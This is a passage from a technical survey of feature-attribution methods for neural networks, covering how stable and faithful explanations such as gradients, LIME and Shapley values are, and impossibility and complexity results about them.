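Both measures depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten makes each measure ten times smaller, so comparisons between methods need a common scale.

The small network has a boundary where $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. Two inputs 0.02 apart, on either side of it, give:

| | At (0.5, 0.49) | At (0.5, 0.51) | Change divided by distance |
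| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exact weights | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 71 |
| One-at-a-time removal | (0.50, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.50) | 0.71 |
| Shapley values | (0.50, 0.49) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.79 |

The output and the perturbation scores barely change, while the exact weights drop from 1 to 0. If the inputs were only 0.002 apart, the figure for the weights would be about 707, and it keeps growing as the inputs get closer. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite. Here it is $\sqrt{2}$ for the weights whenever $r$ is just large enough to reach the other side.

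A removal score is the difference between a network's outputs for the intact and altered inputs. In a ReLU network, both outputs change continuously with the input. If each changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the removal score changes by at most $2K$ per unit. No such limit applies to slopes, which can change abruptly between nearby inputs.

Chu and colleagues claim that OpenBox gives similar inputs similar explanations, but their argument covers only pairs of inputs in the same region. The nearby points (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51) are in different regions, and OpenBox gives both features equal weight at the first and no weight at the second. In larger networks, most inputs can be alone in their regions, so the argument covers very few pairs.

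### What happens in trained networks

Chu and colleagues contrast OpenBox with existing methods, which they call inconsistent and fragile. They cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), who tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. This evidence also counts against OpenBox, because the gradients tested were those of the logit, which in a ReLU network are OpenBox's decision features.

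Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 of its 256 levels. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. In a picture 224 pixels wide, two random rankings would share about 2%, so the maps kept some of their content.

Deliberately chosen changes disrupted the explanations more. One moved the highlighted area from a truck to the cloud above it, although the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to manipulate.

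Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this instability partly to the large number of inputs. If the score is a curved function of one weighted sum, $w \cdot x$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the sum by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For a weight vector of length 1, this can reach $28\epsilon$ with 784 inputs and $388\epsilon$ with 150,528. Consistent with this, their small CIFAR-10 images were less affected than their ImageNet photographs. But this model can't explain a change in the ranking of inputs, because all its slopes grow or shrink by the same factor. For the ranking to change, several neurons have to respond differently, as they do when some switch on or off.

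Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested perturbation methods. When they added slight noise to a handwritten digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but the maps from LIME and occlusion changed greatly. They then searched for nearby inputs whose explanations differed most from the original. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a nearly identical picture with a very different gradient map, although the network's probability only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

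They conclude that perturbation methods are more prone to instability than gradient methods, which is the reverse of what happens at the boundary in $g$. Some of the difference may come from sampling noise, because they don't say whether they fixed LIME's random seed. If we estimate the Shapley values at B from 100 random orders, two runs typically differ by 0.1. Dividing that difference by a distance of 0.01 gives an apparent Lipschitz value of 10 even if the true scores don't change.

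LIME's superpixels are another source of change in its explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's poor results to its explanations being sparse and based on superpixels. Occlusion uses no random sampling, but the network's output may be more sensitive to changes in the input when a patch of the digit is missing than when the digit is whole.

Yeh and colleagues found the opposite ranking for KernelSHAP. Its maximum sensitivity on MNIST was 0.35, compared with 0.56 for gradients and 0.47 for integrated gradients (both multiplied by the input). Its maximum sensitivity was also the lowest of the three on CIFAR-10. Neither family of methods is always more stable.

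### When is a change a fault?

If two runs with the same settings give different explanations, at least one of them must contain an error, because the network and the input are the same. If the explanation changes when the settings change, the two explanations usually measure different things. Changes between inputs are harder to judge.

At the boundary in $g$, both lists of weights are correct, because the slopes change from 1 to 0. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between their maps to the network rather than to the method, because the gradient correctly measures the network's slopes at both inputs.

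The weights can still mislead someone who reads them as the effect of removing a feature. If a tester removes one feature at random, the infidelity of the weights is 0 at (0.5, 0.49) and 0.245 at (0.5, 0.51). Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation changes much more than the output around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on what it is for. Suppose a classifier relies partly on background noise that matters in some pictures and not in others. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noisy pixels, even if they change from one picture to the next, but someone trying to learn about the objects in the pictures may want an explanation that is more stable than the network.

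In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan proposes a test based on a different idea, that an explanation should change most when the prediction does. The test hides random superpixels, ranks them by their effect on the prediction and by their effect on the explanation, and compares the two rankings. This would catch an explanation that changes for no reason, but it can also penalise correct ones. For example, setting $x_1$ to 0 at B leaves the output at 1 but raises the removal score of $x_2$ from 0 to 1. That rise is correct, because the output now depends on $x_2$ alone.

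*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar the SHAP scores are for texts with the same label. Low similarity isn't necessarily a fault, because two reviews can be positive for different reasons. The measure also picks up noise from SHAP itself, as Sakib, Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

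### Leaving out changed predictions

If a change to a picture makes the network predict another class, the explanation should change too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that stability tests often include such cases and so don't separate unstable explanations from unstable predictions. Their benchmark, FASS, compares the explanations for the original and changed pictures only if the network's top class is the same for both.

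The experiments used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four networks. They applied five changes to each image: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brighter pixels, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. Without the filter, the prediction changed in up to 99% of the compared pairs.

FASS combines three comparisons. It measures whether the maps have a similar local structure, whether they rank the pixels alike, and how much the 100 highest values overlap (shared values divided by all values in either list). The study reports rank correlation on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation. Converted to the usual scale, where that is 0, the ImageNet averages are:

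| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

GradientSHAP is a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. The order of the combined scores was the same on all three datasets, and the choice of method mattered more than the choice of network.

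Grad-CAM leads partly because its maps are coarse. It scores a 7 × 7 grid and enlarges the result, which smooths out small differences. LIME came last overall, but its top 100 values overlapped slightly more than those of integrated gradients. That comparison isn't very meaningful, because LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. With about 100 superpixels per image, the choice of the top 100 values is largely arbitrary.

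FASS also compares the maps pixel by pixel without undoing the rotation or shift. If an object moves by 20 pixels, a faithful map should move with it, but FASS counts that movement as instability. The study also does not report how much LIME changes between runs on the same picture, so LIME's score mixes sampling noise with the effect of the altered input.

The MS-COCO explanations apparently describe an untrained classifier, because the researchers replaced each network's last layer with a new one for 80 classes and did no training on that dataset.

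Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The highest shares of unchanged predictions for the five kinds of change average 41%, so no dataset's average should exceed that, but the study reports 63.3% for ImageNet. It also reports that the lowest Grad-CAM score of any network on ImageNet is 0.790, but the average over all four networks is 0.722, and an average can't be lower than the lowest score. The ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the exact scores, and separating changed predictions from changed explanations is sound despite these inconsistencies.

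### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad's averaging can remove such jumps. For $g$, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature gives average weights of (0.53, 0.53) at (0.5, 0.49) and (0.47, 0.47) at (0.5, 0.51). But neither pair of weights matches the slopes of $g$ at the input it explains.

Smoothing also changes how well the weights predict the effect of removing one feature:

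| Input | Infidelity of exact weights | Infidelity of smoothed weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.49) | 0 | 0.055 |
| (0.5, 0.51) | 0.245 | 0.066 |
| Average | 0.123 | 0.060 |

The average error falls by half, but the explanation for the first input gets worse. According to Sarpong and Commey, the real conflict is between being faithful at one input and being faithful on average around it.

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity under certain conditions. In one of their MNIST experiments, it cut the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity barely changed. On CIFAR-10, sensitivity stayed at 1.15 while infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging explanations over a region can also drastically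 reduce faithfulness.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's scores can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the network's steepest slope divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so adding more noise gives a stronger guarantee of stability. The limit doesn't depend on the number of features, and it also applies to C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs.

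But too much noise makes the explanations uninformative, because they become nearly the same for different inputs. With a standard deviation of 10, the smoothed weights of $g$ are about 0.03 at both inputs and at A and B. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation is the most stable.

Smoothing also brings back sampling noise. Near the boundary, about half of the noisy copies have weights of (1, 1) and the rest (0, 0), so an average over 50 copies has a standard error of 0.07.

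### Smoother networks and certificates

Another remedy is to make the network smoother. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that explanations tend to be stable when a network's output changes gradually around most inputs. Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, made gradient explanations more stable and more faithful. As with retraining on masked inputs, the explanations then describe a different network from the original.

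A certificate of stability gives an upper limit on how much explanations change, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose one that works without knowing how smooth the network is. In outline:

1. For each of a set of test inputs, sample some neighbours and compute the explanation for each.
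2. Divide the change in the explanation by the distance to the neighbour, and record a value near the top of the range.
3. Rank these values across the test inputs and use one near the top as the limit. With 99 inputs, the 90th smallest value gives 90% confidence for a new one.

The guarantee requires the new input to come from the same population as the test inputs, or from one that differs in a known and limited way. It covers only sampled neighbours, so a deliberately chosen neighbour, like those in Ghorbani's attacks, may exceed the limit. It also allows some inputs to exceed the limit. For example, if only 5% of inputs are close enough to a boundary to have neighbours on the other side, the 90% limit for a ReLU network's exact weights is zero, even though the weights may jump for those 5%.

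Shakhovska and colleagues apply the idea to a deep network after smoothing its explanations. Many of their other stability results measure how far a model's overall pattern of attributions moves when they train it on less data. For a linear text classifier, that distance rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training examples to 0.33 with 300. This is useful to know before deploying a model, but it doesn't show how stable any single explanation is.

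Certifying a slow method would also take a lot of computation. With 99 test inputs, 100 neighbours each and 5,000 masks per explanation, LIME would need about 50 million runs of the network. A method that gave the same explanation for every input would get a perfect certificate, because the limit covers only stability. Someone can also deliberately build a model so that perturbation-based explanations misdescribe it.

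## What have theorems shown to be impossible?

A proof can show that every method with certain properties must fail on some network, however well anyone implements it, while an experiment can show only that a method fails on the networks tested.

### Two functions with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions about moving one feature some way from its present value. For example, would a higher income raise an applicant's chance of a loan or lower it? They proved that an attribution can be no better than guessing at such questions if it has two properties:

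- It is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline (one reference input or many).
- It is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that some baseline values lie outside the range of movement in question. It also assumes that the user cannot rule out models that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear beyond it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

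Two functions are enough to show the problem:

$$f_{\text{up}} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_{\text{down}} = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) + x_2$$

| Input | $f_{\text{up}}$ | $f_{\text{down}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 1) | 2.1 | 1.9 |

With a baseline of 0, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1, 1) for both functions. Someone who sees only these values can't tell whether raising $x_1$ would raise the output.

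The general proof takes two functions with any chosen behaviours near the input and adjusts each function's slope farther away until the average over the baseline gives both the same score. Suppose a user who sees that score answers "up" with probability $q$. The user is then right with probability $q$ for the function that goes up and $1 - q$ for the one that goes down, the same as if they had guessed "up" with probability $q$ without looking at the network.

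### Which methods does the theorem reach?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal replacement have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but leave the proof to future work.

One-at-a-time removal isn't complete, since it gives the small network $g$ scores of (0, 0) at B = (1, 1). The proof still covers it because every function the proof constructs is a sum of one-feature functions, for which removal scores equal Shapley values. In the example, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE can't tell the functions apart either if they replace features with 0, because the functions give the same output on all four masked inputs.

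The theorem does not cover the local linear model. Its weights at (1, 1) are (1, 1) for $f_{\text{up}}$ and (−1, 1) for $f_{\text{down}}$, which are correct for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a feature matters if the change is small enough. For larger changes it can fail. With a weight of −1, lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.2 should raise $f_{\text{down}}$ by 0.8, but the output falls by 0.4.

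The impossibility result doesn't apply to the local linear model because the model doesn't satisfy completeness. At A = (0.4, 0.3) and at (0.3, 0.2), $g$ has the same local formula but outputs 0.7 and 0.5. Scores based only on the formula would be the same at both points, so they couldn't add up to both outputs.

### Typical models and typical questions

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, using the functions $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, any complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ has a different sign from the slope for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

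The proof assumes that the baseline's mean is 0, but the stated conditions don't include this assumption. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. A nearby baseline can therefore make sign disagreements much less common.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The LIME in these tests added noise to the features instead of masking them, so its successes don't carry over to the usual version.

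In both examples, the Shapley values still correctly describe the effect of removing $x_1$. Setting it to 0 lowers each function by 1, as the scores indicate. The theorem is a reason not to use the scores to decide whether to increase or decrease a feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example of reading too much into Shapley values. Researchers designing clinical trials took values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't strictly cover this case if each criterion is either applied or not, but the inference can still fail. For example, if an output is 1 when exactly one of two criteria applies and 0 otherwise, both Shapley values are 0 when both apply, yet dropping either criterion changes the output.

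Shapley values satisfy both of the theorem's properties, but they can't reliably answer a different question. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey therefore goes too far when it summarises the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the network on inputs that answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes by at least $\epsilon$ when one feature rises by up to $\delta$, and the output can change by at most $L$ per unit. Trying $n$ random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

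$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time if the largest change occurs well inside the range. If the output only starts to change near the end of the range, half as many values reveal the effect, and the user needs 11 queries to detect it more than 90% of the time.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten features, and at that rate 20 features would need about 200 million. The user must also know $L$, or at least a limit on it. For a single feature of a ReLU network with known weights, sampling is unnecessary because one can follow the local linear model to the region's boundary, compute the next linear model, and continue to the end of the range.

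Adding information to the explanation is another way to avoid such impossibility results. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with the functions that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then keep only those with the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

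By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. This is consistent with the result about small changes. A gradient rules out functions with other slopes at that point, but the remaining functions can behave in almost any way a short distance away.

Gradients become informative when slopes and curvature are known to be low, and SHAP does when the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues also show that an explanation can become informative if it specifies a neighbourhood in which it is guaranteed to hold. OpenBox does this for its weights by reporting the boundaries of the region where they apply. But when most regions contain a single training case, as in the credit data, the guarantee covers very little.

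### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods all fit a linear model to the network. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and whether the linear model has to match the network's outputs or its slopes:

| Method | Altered inputs | Matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | input plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
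| SmoothGrad | input plus normal noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | input plus normal noise | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | input multiplied by a number just below 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | masked inputs, weighted differently by each method | outputs |

The list doesn't include RISE or optimised masks. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the scheme.

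Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to any class $\mathcal{H}$ of simple models and any suitable measure of error. Let

$$d = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \max_{x} \; \text{error of } h \text{ at } x$$

Let $d$ be the largest error that the best model in $\mathcal{H}$, the class of simple models, makes on any input. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in another. This is because the explanation is itself a member of $\mathcal{H}$, so it must have an error of at least $d$ at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

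For $g$ on the square where both features lie between 0 and 1, $d$ is 0.25 if $\mathcal{H}$ contains all linear models with an intercept. The equally weighted fit, with slopes of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.25, achieves this value. The exact formula at A, $x_1 + x_2$, has no error in its own region but is off by 1 at B.

The bad neighbourhood may be far from the input, so an explanation may still be accurate where its user needs it. The theorem also rules nothing out when $d = 0$, which happens when the network is itself a simple model. Han and colleagues use that case to choose between methods, arguing that an explanation of a linear network should recover the network's weights. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do so, while the other five methods return each weight times the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data.

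This recommendation favours one question over another. If an investor wants to know where the capital came from, the right answer is the weight times the amount invested.

In their experiments, which methods did best depended on how the test altered the features. For a network that predicted life expectancy, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, so a smaller change in output meant a better score. Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the test set those features to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise to them.

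Sarpong and Commey take results like these to mean that choosing a method is a modelling decision. That is fair, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because once the user has fixed the altered inputs and the measure of error, the best linear explanation is the one that minimises that error.

### Can an explanation be both faithful and stable?

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) requires a reliable explanation to be stable, meaning that the explanations of two nearby inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. A complete attribution can't meet this requirement where the model's output jumps.

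Its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so if the output jumps by 1, so does their sum. With $d$ features, at least one score must then jump by $1/d$ or more, however close together the inputs are. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses the same sum to show that SHAP values can be stable only where the model is stable.

The logits of a ReLU network change continuously with the input, so this conflict doesn't arise when explaining them. It can arise for explanations of the final decision, which switches abruptly from "reject" to "approve", and for decision trees, whose outputs change in steps.

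A similar conflict arises for the slopes of a ReLU network. Suppose the exact slopes on the two sides of a boundary differ by a distance $J$. An explanation that stays within $\eta$ of them on both sides must jump by at least $J - 2\eta$ at the boundary. An explanation that doesn't jump must be wrong by at least $J/2$ on at least one side.

For $g$, the weights change from (1, 1) to (0, 0) at the boundary, so $J = \sqrt{2}$ and a continuous explanation must differ from the exact weights by at least $J/2 \approx 0.71$ on one side. SmoothGrad's weights at the boundary, (0.5, 0.5), differ from the exact weights by exactly $J/2$ on both sides.

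Removal scores and Shapley values with a fixed replacement avoid this conflict, since they change continuously in a ReLU network.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe a related result by Fokkema and others (2022) that does apply to networks with continuous outputs. It shows that continuous attributions can fail to indicate which way to change an input to get a desired decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose score is above 1 or below −1. Applicants just above 0 should raise their scores and those just below 0 should lower them, but a continuous attribution can't switch from "raise" to "lower" without passing through a value that indicates neither.

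Sengupta and colleagues prove a limit on how much explanations change when the model's output changes gradually. Their proof assumes that the explanation depends only on the output, which isn't true of Shapley values. For example, the inputs (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4) both give the output $g$ = 0.7, but their Shapley values are in opposite orders.

They call stability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, though one of their own comparisons casts doubt on whether it is necessary. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 out of 1 for stability over time, yet a linear model trained on its top-ranked features explained 87% of the variation in the target. When the linear model was trained on the top-ranked features from a constant explanation, which had a perfect stability score of 1, it explained none of the variation.

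*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns stability across models rather than inputs. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, so no single ranking of all the features can be faithful to every model. The paper proposes averaging over many models. This conflict doesn't arise when explaining one particular network, and an average would be less faithful to that network.

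### Explanations that are too hard to compute

A well-defined explanation may still take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision regardless of the other features. If $g$'s features can only be 0 or 1 and the decision is whether the output reaches 1, either feature alone is such a set at B.

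For a single neuron with a threshold, it is easy to find the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. An algorithm can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and add them from the top until the rest can't overturn it. For decision trees, the problem is already NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For networks with several layers, it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. The added difficulty arises because even checking one proposed set can require trying all the values of the other features. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.5 billion ways to choose a set to keep and assign values to the rest.

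Preservation masks and extremal perturbations avoid part of this difficulty by using one replacement for each removed feature. Finding the smallest mask is still NP-hard in general. A ReLU network can represent any logical formula, so finding a mask that keeps the output high can mean finding values that make a formula true. Gradient descent therefore can't guarantee the smallest mask for every network.

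The same idea shows that exact Shapley values are hard to compute. Let $F$ be a network that outputs 1 if the kept features make a formula true and 0 otherwise. Add a feature $y$ and a final neuron:

$$\text{ReLU}(F + y - 1)$$

An algorithm that quickly computed exact Shapley values for every ReLU network could also quickly solve every problem in NP. Suppose a network outputs 1 when a Boolean formula is true and an extra feature $y$ is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. Suppose also that every feature is 1 in the input and 0 when removed. Restoring $y$ then raises the output only if the kept features make the formula true, so the Shapley value of $y$ is above 0 exactly when some set of features makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete.

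This result applies to exact values in the worst case, and approximate values are much easier to compute. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, about 3,000 random orderings of the features are enough to estimate one feature's Shapley value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. But if only one in a million masks makes the formula true, the estimate will probably be 0, and the user can't tell whether the true value is 0 or just very small.

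Some ReLU networks also allow exact calculation of Shapley values. Suppose all features and replacements are 0 or 1, and the first hidden layer has two neurons whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. Many masks then produce the same totals at both neurons and so the same output. One can therefore count the masks with each combination of size and totals instead of running the network on each mask. With 100 features, each Shapley value requires at most about a million combinations, compared with about $10^{30}$ masks.
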